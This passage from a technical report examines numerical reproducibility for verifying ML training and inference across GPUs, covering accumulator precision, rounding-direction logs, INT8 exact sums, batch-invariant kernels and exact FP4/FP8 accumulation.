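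A verifier without a matching GPU could run a software model of it, but this is much slower and the model has to be right in every detail. A model that missed the effect of the product's exponent gave wrong results for 22.5% of random FP16 inputs on the V100 and 13% on the H100. Khattak and Mikaitis found another missing rule, for extremely small bfloat16 products, after a user reported a mismatch on GitHub. Passing millions of random tests is therefore good evidence that a model is correct, but not proof.

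### The 13-bit accumulator for FP8

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800 GPUs, a variant of the H100. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), these chips keep only about 14 bits when adding FP8 products, and in a test with 4,096 terms per sum the largest relative error was nearly 2%. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) later put the figure at 13 fractional bits, which agrees with the bit-accurate models.

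DeepSeek addressed this by moving the partial sum to the GPU's ordinary FP32 units after every 128 products. In trials on models of 16 and 230 billion parameters, the accuracy loss relative to BF16 stayed below 0.25%. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* attributes this to the more precise sums and the fine-grained scale factors.

The 2% is error, not honest discrepancy, because two H800s that run the same kernel cut off the same bits and agree exactly. The short accumulator creates honest discrepancy when the verifier's chip or kernel differs from the prover's.

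Suppose a sum of 4,096 products with random signs ends between 1 and 2. Each product loses up to 2⁻¹³ when the chip aligns it with the running total. The losses partly cancel, leaving an error of roughly 0.003, almost half a bfloat16 step. A Hopper prover (such as an H100 or H800) and a Blackwell verifier (such as a B200) would then store different bfloat16 values for roughly a third of such outputs. DeepSeek's remedy reduces the error by a factor of about ten, so a few per cent of the values would still differ.

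A single GPU can add FP8 products at two different precisions. Khattak and Mikaitis found that an older type of instruction on the H100 converts FP8 inputs to FP16 and keeps 25 bits, while the newer FP8 instruction keeps 13. Declaring "FP8 on an H100" is therefore not enough. The prover should also name the instruction and state how often the program moves partial sums to FP32.

Blackwell keeps 25 bits when accumulating FP8 products. Its FP4 instructions are even more precise, because the product of two nonzero FP4 elements has a magnitude between 0.25 and 36, a range small enough to make exact addition easy. Xie and colleagues found that the chip adds groups of 16 products without rounding, then combines the scaled groups with 35 fractional bits. For older chips, they suggest running FP8 products through the slower 16-bit instructions.

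### What a better accumulator changes

The probability of a flip is d/s, so it falls in proportion to d. In the earlier examples, d was 2⁻²⁰ for values between 1 and 2, which is eight times the FP32 spacing. If two FP64 sums also differ by eight FP64 spacings, d is 2⁻⁴⁹. The bfloat16 spacing s is 2⁻⁷, so the probability of a flip is 2⁻⁴².

| Sum | Stored result | Share that flips | Flips in a billion values | Flips in 10¹⁵ values |
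|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | bfloat16 | 1 in 8,192 | 122,000 | 1.2 × 10¹¹ |
| FP64 | FP32 | 1 in 67 million | 15 | 15 million |
| FP64 | bfloat16 | 1 in 4.4 trillion | 0.0002 | 230 |

For inference, a probability of 2⁻⁴² is negligible. If a model stores 200 vectors of 4,096 values for each token, a 1,000-token answer involves fewer than a billion values, so two honest FP64 runs that store values in bfloat16 would almost always agree bit for bit.

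Large training runs involve many more values. If each step stores 100 tensors of 16 billion values each, the size of the large batch described earlier, the run reaches 10¹⁵ values after about 600 steps. At that rate, even a 50-step replay should contain about 19 flips.

A more precise accumulator does not shrink these flips, and each one still spreads through the later layers. A verifier who compares hashes would reject the honest prover from the first flip on.

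### Recording the direction of rounding

Srivastava and colleagues handle the remaining flips with a log. The prover trains in FP64, rounds the output of every layer to FP32 in both the forward and backward passes, and records "down", "up" or "ignore" for each value. The verifier also computes in FP64 and follows the log when it rounds.

The verifier should not follow the prover's direction every time. The paper distinguishes three cases, which are easiest to see with rounding to whole numbers:

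| Case | Prover's value | Verifier's value | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.49, rounds down to 2 | 2.51, would round up to 3 | Copy "down" and store 2 |
| B | 2.99, rounds up to 3 | 3.01, rounds down to 3 | Ignore "up", which would give 4 |
| C | 3.01, rounds down to 3 | 2.99, rounds up to 3 | Ignore "down", which would give 2 |

The prover therefore records a direction only if its value is farther than a threshold τ from the number it rounds to. Srivastava and colleagues require d to be smaller than both s and 2τ. These conditions still allow some wrong corrections, but setting τ to s/4 and keeping d below s/4 prevents them. A value that might cross a midpoint is then always more than s/4 from its rounded result, so the prover records its direction. A value that might lie on the other side of a representable number is always within s/4 of that number, so the prover marks it "ignore".

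They also searched for the largest safe threshold for each type of layer by comparing GPUs on random inputs. The thresholds were 0.305 spacings for convolutions, 0.465 for linear layers and 0.499 for normalisation layers, where 0.5 is the midpoint. These tolerances are calibrated on a sample, so the log can miss a flip if a later input produces a larger difference than any in the sample. After a missed flip, an honest prover fails every subsequent hash comparison.

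Srivastava and colleagues tested the scheme on an A40, a Titan XP and an RTX 2080 Ti. They trained the image classifier ResNet-50 (23 million parameters) from scratch and fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 (117 million parameters). With the log, every pair of GPUs produced identical FP32 weights. When they rounded from FP64 to FP32 without the log, the runs still diverged.

The verifier rarely needed the log, correcting about 25 values per step for ResNet-50 and 21 for GPT-2. According to the paper, the ResNet-50 corrections were at most 0.000002% of the logged values, which is close to the 0.0000015% that d/s gives for FP64 sums stored in FP32.

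Srivastava and colleagues also repeated the test with up to six more significand bits removed. Each removed bit doubles the spacing s, so the flip rate, and with it the number of corrections, should halve each time, which is roughly what happened for ResNet-50.

| Extra bits removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections per step, measured | 25 | 12 | 5 | 3.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
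| Corrections per step, if they halve | 25 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The zeros do not mean a prover could drop the log, since even one flip every few steps would add up to thousands over a full training run.

Storage is the main overhead. Packing five log entries into each byte and compressing the file reduced the log to 96 megabytes per step for ResNet-50 and 20 megabytes for GPT-2. Over the roughly 78,000 steps of the ResNet-50 run, the log takes up about 7.5 terabytes, for a model whose weights take up less than 100 megabytes. A training step took the prover 28 seconds instead of 24 for ResNet-50, and 11 instead of 8 for GPT-2. The verifier took 31 and 13.5 seconds, respectively. The baseline is a run without rounding or disk writing, so these comparisons may leave out the time added by FP64 itself.

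### Whether the log helps a dishonest prover

A prover who knows the verifier's GPU can work out which values the verifier will find close to a midpoint, and choose which way to round each one. With n such values, the prover can choose among 2ⁿ models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this set is small because n is small, and that every model in it comes from the correct data and settings.

The number of possible models is large, since about 25 free choices per training step give 33 million combinations for a single step, and a full run has tens of thousands of steps. The better reason to expect a small effect is that each choice moves one value only to an adjacent FP32 number. Srivastava and colleagues also report that models trained on different GPUs ended up 1.1 apart in their weights, compared with 133 for models trained on the data in a different order. But those runs were honest,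 so nobody was steering the rounding. The paper leaves the effect of deliberately chosen directions to future work.

The verifier's correction rule also needs a check. As published, it follows any recorded direction that conflicts with the verifier's own rounding, even if the verifier's value is far from a midpoint. A prover could record "down" for 2.9 and make the verifier store 2. The verifier should follow the log only if its own value lies within the largest honest d of a midpoint, and otherwise treat the entry as evidence of cheating. Using τ as the limit would be far too loose, since a threshold of s/4 would let a prover manipulate half of all values.

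With this check, a prover can steer about 2d/s of the values. For FP64 sums stored in FP32, that is one in 34 million if d is 2⁻⁴⁹. For FP32 sums stored in bfloat16, it is one in 4,096 if d is 2⁻²⁰, and each choice moves the value by up to 0.8%. These shares are minimums, because the check has to allow for the largest honest difference, not just a typical one. A more precise accumulator makes d smaller, so it also lets a dishonest prover steer fewer values.

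### Logs for bfloat16 and FP8

For a bfloat16 model, the prover would not need FP64, because GPUs already add bfloat16 products with roughly FP32 precision and round at the end. The prover would only need to start logging the rounding directions. The verifier, however, would have to correct about one in every 8,192 values instead of one in every 67 million.

In the example with 100 tensors of 16 billion values, the published encoding would take about 330 gigabytes per step, at 1.6 bits per value. Most of those entries are unnecessary, because any honest difference is likely to be much smaller than s/4. If the prover recorded only values within 16 times the typical d of a midpoint, it would record one value in 256. Storing their positions and directions would take about 8 gigabytes per step.

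As with block scales, a prover whose hardware reproduces its own results exactly could store only a hash of each step's log and regenerate the log when the verifier asks for it.

When a result is near zero, cancellation can make d larger than s/4, and the recorded direction then no longer identifies the right number. If results are roughly normally distributed with typical magnitudes around 1, this affects about one output in 1,300. The prover can record these values in full.

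For FP8, the log has to include the scale factors, because a recorded rounding direction is only useful if both runs round to the same set of numbers. The log also takes up more space relative to the data as precision falls. At 1.6 bits per value, it is a tenth the size of the data in bfloat16, a fifth in FP8 and two fifths in FP4. With a log that large, the prover might as well store some tensors directly.

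A log of rounding directions is a poor substitute for a seed when the run rounds stochastically. The prover would have to record a direction for every value, and the verifier could not tell whether the directions were random or chosen. A committed seed fixes the point at which each value switches from rounding down to rounding up, so the log needs to cover only the values close to their switching points.

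### Keeping FP32 between operations

Yuan and colleagues developed LayerCast for inference. It keeps enough digits throughout the computation for the differences to stay small, rather than rounding them away and recording the exceptions. It stores the weights in bfloat16 but converts each layer's weights to FP32 just before using them, and does all the arithmetic in FP32.

Ordinary bfloat16 inference already adds in FP32, so LayerCast's benefit comes mainly from not rounding activations to bfloat16 between operations. In the simplified model of successive layers, the discrepancy levels off at about the spacing of the stored values, which is 65,536 times finer in FP32 than in bfloat16.

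Full FP32 inference takes twice the memory and twice the time of bfloat16. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32, but it does the same arithmetic, so it should be about as slow. Fewer than 3.4% of its outputs diverged across GPU counts and batch sizes, compared with more than 90% in bfloat16 on MATH500.

This rate would probably be higher on harder tasks with longer outputs. On the hardest of the three coding benchmarks, 24% of the Qwen-based reasoning model's outputs and 30% of the Llama-based model's still diverged in full FP32, after about 5,800 and 3,800 tokens on average. In bfloat16, every output diverged, after fewer than 50 tokens on average. LayerCast performs the same FP32 arithmetic, so a verifier should expect similar results and should not reject a long answer because of one different token. It can instead check the prover's tokens one by one with a tolerance, which can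 be much tighter in FP32.

### When to require more precision

If the prover and the verifier use the same kernels on chips that add in the same way, even a 13-bit accumulator gives a discrepancy of zero, so more precise sums are unnecessary. Higher precision matters most when the hardware differs and the existing accumulator is short, as with FP8 on Hopper or software that keeps partial sums in bfloat16. Moving those sums to FP32 adds fairly little overhead and removes much of the discrepancy.

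Going from FP32 to FP64 is harder to justify. It can make short inference runs agree almost every time, but a large training replay would still need a log for the last few flips. Some AI chips are also poorly suited to FP64. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, the H800 has reduced FP64 performance to comply with regulations.

A verifier cannot add precision after the run, because changing the accumulator changes the computation. If the prover trained with 13-bit sums and the verifier replays with FP32 sums, the discrepancy includes the error of the prover's accumulator, and an honest prover can look dishonest. The same happens if a provider serves a model in ordinary bfloat16 and the verifier checks it with LayerCast. The prover has to adopt the more precise arithmetic before the run and bear its overhead throughout, even if the verifier later checks only a small part.

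## Exact sums and bitwise equality

A more precise accumulator makes rounding flips rarer, but a long training replay still contains some. Integer arithmetic can remove them, because integer addition involves no rounding. Some low-precision formats are integer formats, so using fewer bits can make a run easier to verify.

### Why integer sums agree in any order

INT8 quantization stores each weight and activation as a whole number from −128 to 127, together with a scale. One output of a matrix product is then

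output = (a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a_K·w_K) × s_a × s_w

where the aᵢ and wᵢ are the stored integers, s_a is the activations' scale and s_w is the weights' scale. The tensor cores add the products in a 32-bit integer (INT32) register. As long as the sum fits in the register, every order of addition gives the same result, so each GPU can split the sum however it likes.

Whether the sum fits depends on the number of terms, K. Chen (2026), in *The Integer Alibi*, derived the limit for INT8 versions of Qwen3, a family of open language models. The weights reached −128 but the activations stayed between −127 and 127, so no product could exceed 128 × 127 = 16,256. The sum of K products therefore has a magnitude of at most 16,256·K, which has to stay below 2³¹:

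16,256·K < 2³¹, so K ≤ 132,104

The longest sums in these models had 12,288 terms, less than a tenth of the limit. If weights and activations could both be −128, the limit would drop only slightly, to 131,071.

The guarantee requires hardware that adds in 32 bits. Chen notes that some x86 processors first add pairs of products in a 16-bit register that clips large values. A label such as "INT4" doesn't ensure integer arithmetic either, because many models store integer weights but convert them back to floating point before multiplying. The only truly random results in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* came from a kernel that did this conversion and combined its partial sums in whatever order they finished.

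Rounding returns when the kernel applies the scales. One kernel may compute (sum × s_a) × s_w and another sum × (s_a × s_w). If each product is rounded to three significant digits, 89 × 0.123 × 0.457 gives 4.98 in the first order and 5.00 in the second. GPUs multiply by the scales in FP32 and then round to bfloat16, whose spacing is 65,536 times that of FP32. By the d/s rule, the order should change only a few outputs per million, and Chen measured about five per million.

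### Two kernels that never agreed

Chen ran the models on a single RTX 4090, a consumer GPU, and changed only the INT8 kernel, using one from NVIDIA's CUTLASS library and one written in Triton, a language for GPU programs. Given identical integers, the two kernels produced identical outputs in only 8 of the 196 linear layers of the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 10 of the 252 in the 8-billion-parameter model. Their outputs never differed by more than one bfloat16 step.

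These rare one-step differences changed the text every time. In the smaller model, each kernel reproduced its own text exactly after a restart, but the two kernels produced different texts for all 64 prompts in the largest test. When both were given the same fixed text to continue, their next tokens differed at 4.7% of positions.

That is many times the roughly 0.3% estimated earlier for bfloat16 models on different GPUs. The models differ, but a likely reason is that an INT8 model rounds its activations to 8 bits before every linear layer, so a small difference can grow towards the coarse INT8 spacing. Exact sums help a verifier most when they leave no difference, because low precision still enlarges any difference that enters elsewhere.

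Exact sums remove the part of the discrepancy that grows with the length of the sum. When Chen compared two FP8 kernels, 8% of outputs differed for sums of 512 terms and 53% for sums of 32,768. The INT8 kernels, whose sums are exact, differed in only 18 of about 3.7 million outputs over the same range, with no clear trend. The contrast may be smaller on newer chips, because Chen's RTX 4090 belongs to the same generation as the L40S, whose tensor cores keep only 13 fractional bits for FP8 products.

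### Faults that a tolerance cannot see

If two correct kernels can differ by one step, a verifier has to accept a one-step difference. Chen's follow-up, *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, measures which faults go undetected under that tolerance. Chen built a reference calculation with exact sums, introduced faults into it, and ran a set of checks on the results. The 8,232 cases covered 196 layers, two types of scale, and faults that affected one output, 1% of outputs, or all of them. Five kinds of fault changed the scaling or rounding of the sum.

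| Fault | Did any check detect it? |
|---|---|
| Round the scales to bfloat16 before using them | Never |
| Round to bfloat16 between the two multiplications | Never |
| Multiply the two scales together first | Never |
| Apply the weight scale inside the sum, making it a floating-point sum | Never |
| Cut off the final result instead of rounding to nearest | Only with power-of-two scales |

When one of these faults changed an output, it changed the value by at most one bfloat16 spacing, which was exactly the tolerance of the check on ordinary outputs. No smaller tolerance is usable, because bfloat16 values are whole spacings apart and a tolerance of zero would reject correct kernels. The checks did catch every case in which the two calculations received different inputs. These mismatches often moved outputs by hundreds or thousands of spacings.

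A verifier can do somewhat better by also counting how many outputs differ, which Chen's check did not do. Truncating every final result instead of rounding it would change about half of all outputs, whereas the two correct kernels differ in five outputs per million. The verifier would still miss a fault that affects only a few outputs. It would correctly accept a different order of multiplication, since either order is an honest choice.

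### Scales that are powers of two

A verifier can require bitwise equality if the weight scales are powers of two. Barring overflow or underflow, multiplying by a power of two does not round, so both orders of multiplication give the same result. The activation scales, which the program computes for each token, need not be powers of two.

Chen first tried replacing each stored weight scale with the nearest power of two. The kernels' outputs then matched, but perplexity rose by 157% because the stored integers had been computed with the old scales. For example, a weight of 0.9 might be stored as 90 with a scale of 0.01. The nearest power of two is 2⁻⁷, or about 0.0078, so the 90 now decodes to 0.70. The follow-up study requantized the original weights with power-of-two scales. Dividing 0.9 by 2⁻⁷ and rounding gives 115, which decodes to 0.898.

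| Model | Layers that match, original scales | Layers that match, power-of-two scales | Texts that match, original scales | Texts that match, power-of-two scales | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8 of 196 | 196 of 196 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | +0.32% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10 of 252 | 252 of 252 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | −0.28% |
| Qwen3-14B | – | – | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | +0.48% |

Only the 14-billion-parameter model's change is clearly more than measurement error. So for these models, agreement between the kernels cost almost nothing in quality.

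However, Chen tested only 64-token texts, on one GPU model, with one family of language models and one pair of kernels. The argument about integer sums applies to any GPU that adds in INT32, but attention, normalisation and the output layer still use floating point, so their results could differ between GPU types.

They may already matter on one GPU. A model reads a prompt in a single pass but generates its answer token by token. In Chen's first study, running the same kernel both ways changed 8.6% of tokens with the original scales and 2.9% with power-of-two scales. Chen did not find the source of the remaining differences. A verifier who checks an answer in a single pass, which is much faster than generating it again, should therefore not expect exact equality even from such a model.

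If the software computes one activation scale for a whole batch, another user's request can also change the scale and therefore the result. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) found that text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) from one INT8 program changed by up to 0.03 depending on the other inputs in the batch, compared with about 10⁻⁷ in FP32. Chen's models avoid this problem because each token has its own scale.

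### A training run that others can replay

An entire training run is bitwise reproducible only if every operation gives the same bits, including the operations between matrix products. Donaghy and colleagues achieved this for OPEN-1B, a 1.61-billion-parameter language model trained on 400 billion tokens with 48 H100 GPUs. Their library, RepOps, adds floating-point numbers in one fixed order on all hardware, never fuses a multiplication with an addition, and replaces subnormal numbers with zero because Apple's GPUs do. An auditor can replay a step on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor and compare hashes.

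RepOps also fixes the order in which the GPUs combine their gradients, so one machine can do the work of all 48 in turn. At the speed RepOps reached on one server, a single H100 would take about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and more than two years to replay the run. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many auditors to check a few steps each. Engineering problems split the run into seven segments. After each restart, the team repeated some earlier steps and compared the hashes, which tested replay.

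The table compares training speeds with those of standard PyTorch, without the time for computing hashes. Each server has eight GPUs.

| Software | Tokens per second, 1 server | Slowdown | Tokens per second, 6 servers | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, bfloat16 | 288,000 | – | 1,136,000 | – |
| RepOps, bfloat16 | 23,600 | 12.2× | 129,100 | 8.8× |
| RepOps, INT8 | 42,100 | 6.8× | 217,500 | 5.2× |

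The gap narrows with more servers because PyTorch spends a growing share of its time on communication. Hashing the model's state took another 6 seconds per step and reduced the INT8 speed on six servers to 169,400 tokens per second, about 6.7 times slower than PyTorch. The team plans to move the hashing onto the GPUs, which should remove most of that overhead.

INT8 is faster than bfloat16 here partly because it lets RepOps use tensor cores. Integer sums are the same on every chip, but floating-point tensor cores add in ways that no software can make identical. RepOps also uses integer addition for some non-integer inputs. In the backward pass of attention, it adds one set of gradients in a 64-bit fixed-point format, which stores numbers as whole multiples of a tiny unit, so the order of addition doesn't change the result.

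The speed came with lower quality. OPEN-1B's training loss was 0.2 nats higher than its bfloat16 version's, which corresponds to roughly 22% higher perplexity. Fixing the order of additions should not cause such a gap, so most of it probably comes from training in INT8. Chen's much smaller changes do not contradict this, because they are differences between two INT8 versions of a finished model.

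### Why OPEN-1B does not round stochastically

INT8 training of OPEN-1B nearly failed because of the step size, the gap between neighbouring INT8 levels. At first, the software adjusted each channel's step size by gradient descent along with the weights. After about 2,000 training steps, the step sizes had drifted so far that rounding noise overwhelmed the weights. The noise then fed back into the gradients, and their size in the first layers rose above 1,000.

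Stochastic rounding is the standard remedy for instability of this kind. It would have required a counter-based generator inside the optimizer, so that every machine drew the same random bits. RepOps already had such a generator for the starting weights, so this was possible, but it would have added one more component to keep identical on all hardware. Donaghy and colleagues instead recomputed each channel's step size from its current weights at every training step:

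step size = 2 × (average size of the weights) / √127

INT8 covers 127 steps on each side of zero, so the largest weight it can represent is always about 22.5 times the channel's average, and the step size can no longer drift away from the weights. The calculation took about 2% of the training time, whereas switching off quantization would have taken about 70%. It uses no random bits, so an auditor can repeat it with only the weights.

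This solves only one of the problems that stochastic rounding addresses. OPEN-1B stores its weights in bfloat16 without an FP32 copy and rounds them once per step, so round-to-nearest can still discard small updates.

### Making an answer independent of its batch

A verifier who checks inference on the same type of GPU does not need anything as strict as RepOps. The main obstacle is that the order of addition can change with the batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. Batch-invariant kernels keep the order the same.

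The first batch-invariant kernels were slow. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured a peak of 194 trillion operations per second for a batch-invariant matrix product, compared with 527 trillion for NVIDIA's kernel. When one of 11 requests on a server needed reproducible output, total throughput fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels.

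Their own system generates tokens with ordinary kernels and then recomputes them a few dozen at a time in a batch of fixed shape. If a token differs, the system goes back to the last matching token and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction. This works well when few users need reproducible output, but *CoRun* (2026) found it slower than batch-invariant kernels when every request must be reproducible, which would be the case if a verifier could audit any request.

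More recent methods are much faster. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, observed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results change because the server switches between them. They fixed the values that determine which kernel is chosen, and served two large models at 1.04 to 1.17 times the usual time per token. The built-in deterministic modes of two popular inference engines took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the shape of the batch and adds 5.4–6.9% to response times. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's own batch-invariant kernels add negligible overhead when generating text.

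A prover could also keep its ordinary kernels and record the batch size of every forward pass. In the experiments in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, the content of the other requests in the batch never changed the result. A verifier with the same GPU type and software could therefore fill the rest of the batch with arbitrary text and get identical bits. This would fail if the whole batch shared an activation scale. The record is one integer per pass, so nearly all the extra work falls on the verifier.

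A verifier without the right GPU could use the paper's emulator, which runs on an ordinary processor and predicts the exact results of an L40, L40S, A100 or H100. Most tests covered single blocks of Qwen3-4B, though one covered a complete forward pass. As well as the sums, the emulator has to reproduce how NVIDIA's chips approximate functions such as exponentials, which depends on the GPU generation. Storing one chip's results for the exponential alone takes a 4-gigabyte table.

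### Matching different types of GPU

Cooper and colleagues designed ReproFuse to give identical results on different GPUs without emulating any of them. It reads the weights in bfloat16, converts them to FP32, and multiplies them on the GPU's general-purpose cores instead of its tensor cores. The general-purpose cores follow the IEEE standard, so a fused multiply-add gives the same bits on every GPU generation. The order of addition depends only on the shape of the matrices, and ReproFuse does not use automatic tuning.

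ReproFuse's results matched across all three GPUs every time on the seven matrix products for which results from NVIDIA's library never did. Cooper and colleagues then compared complete answers from three models on four benchmarks. The table gives the range over the 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

| Method | Problems with different text on at least one pair of GPUs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary bfloat16 | 31–100% |
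| LayerCast (FP32 arithmetic with NVIDIA's library) | 0–0.51% |
| ReproFuse | 0–0.08% |

ReproFuse produced one mismatched token out of 381,426 on that benchmark. The mismatch came from the H100's attention kernel, which ReproFuse does not replace.

Two runs can produce the same text even when their logits differ. Cooper and colleagues found that the gap between the top two logits was identical on the A100 and L40S at 98.4% of positions, but matched at only 9.6% of positions when they compared against the H100. A verifier with an H100 can therefore check an A100's text almost perfectly, but would usually reject an honest prover if it compared hashes of the logits.

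ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, mainly because it reads half as many bytes for each weight. It should still be slower than ordinary bfloat16 inference on long prompts and large batches, where tensor cores help most.

### Whether exactness is worth the lost speed

The usual objection to exactness, that it gives up the fast kernels GPU vendors have spent years developing, is now much weaker for inference on matching hardware, where a log entry or a slowdown of 5–15% can be enough. It is still strong for training that anyone should be able to replay on any chip, because few developers would accept a fivefold slowdown in a large run just to make it easier to check. RepOps reaches about 6% of the GPUs' peak speed, compared with PyTorch's 40%. The library is young, so better engineering could narrow the gap, but it can't remove the part that comes from avoiding floating-point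 tensor cores.

Newer hardware makes INT8 harder to rely on. *Spec Sheets Are Not Kernels* (Chen, 2026) compares NVIDIA's published peak speeds and finds that INT8 is as fast as FP8 on the H200 and B200 but about 30 times slower on the newer B300. vLLM, a widely used inference engine, has no standard INT8 kernel for the B300, so by default an INT8 model loads and then fails at its first forward pass. According to figures in *Ozaki 2.5* (2026), INT8 would be 70 times slower than FP8 on Rubin, NVIDIA's next generation. Switching to four-bit integers would not help, because *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (2026) finds that no instruction on the B200 or B300 multiplies them faster than 8-bit ones.

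FP64 tensor-core speed has also fallen, from 37 trillion operations per second on the B200 to 1.2 trillion on the B300, which makes FP64 training with a rounding log less practical. On the newest chips, a verifier who wants exact sums at full speed would have to get them from FP8 or FP4.

### Exact sums in FP8 and FP4

Floating-point products can be added exactly if the register is wide enough to hold all their digits. *Rethinking floating point for deep learning* (2018) describes such a register, known as a Kulisch accumulator. The hardware shifts each product into position, adds it as an integer, and rounds only once at the end, so the order of addition does not affect the result.

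The width of the register depends on the format's range. Every E4M3 value is a multiple of 2⁻⁹ and at most 448 in magnitude. The product of two such values is therefore a multiple of 2⁻¹⁸ and at most 200,704 in magnitude, which takes 36 bits. Adding 4,096 products takes another 12 bits, and the sign takes one, for a total of 49. The same calculation gives the widths for other formats, without block scales.

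| Input format | Bits for an exact sum of 4,096 products |
|---|---|
| FP4 E2M1 | 21 |
| INT8 | 28 |
| FP8 E4M3 | 49 |
| FP8 E5M2 | 77 |
| FP16 | 93 |
| bfloat16 | 535 |

Exact addition is impractical for general bfloat16 values but easy for FP4, because even an ordinary FP32 accumulator with 24 significant bits could hold the sum. Smaller formats help the verifier in this respect.

Block scales require a wider register. With NVFP4's E4M3 block scales, an exact sum of 4,096 scaled products takes 56 bits, which fits in a 64-bit integer. Both sides can apply the tensor-wide scales after the sum, provided they do so in the same way. MXFP4's power-of-two scales are simpler to apply but can range from 2⁻¹²⁷ to 2¹²⁷, so the worst case takes 529 bits. Real tensors use a much smaller range, and a prover could declare a limit on the scales in advance.

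Several designs add small groups exactly. *Exploring FPGA designs for MX and beyond* (2024) does so for one block at a time on reprogrammable chips. *MXDOTP* (2025), an extension for RISC-V processors, adds eight MXFP8 products and the running total in a 95-bit register. It then rounds the new total to FP32, so the result still depends on the order of the groups of eight. To remove that dependence entirely, a design has to keep the exact total in the register until the end of the sum.

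*CertiSum* proposes exact accumulation for MXFP4 training across platforms. It notes that if implementations fix the summation order instead, two of them can choose different orders and still disagree. An exact sum has only one correctly rounded result, so the prover and verifier need to agree only on the inputs and the final rounding. The microscaling standard does not require exact accumulation, but *FloatLib* (2026), a library of formally verified arithmetic, defines the microscaling dot product as an exact sum followed by one rounding to FP32. A prover could declare that it uses this definition.

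Today's GPUs lack such a register, and even Blackwell drops low-order digits when it combines groups of FP4 products. Software can avoid this loss by splitting numbers into smaller pieces. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) writes integers as base-13 digits that FP4 can represent, and keeps the sums small enough for FP32 to hold exactly. On a Blackwell GPU, the method reproduced INT8 tensor-core results bit for bit. An INT8 model could therefore keep its exact sums on chips that no longer run INT8 quickly, but each INT8 product would take several FP4 products.

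Exact sums guarantee equal results only when the inputs are equal. If two chips compute an exponential in attention slightly differently, they can choose different block scales for the next FP4 inputs. Their sums can then differ even though each sum is exact.
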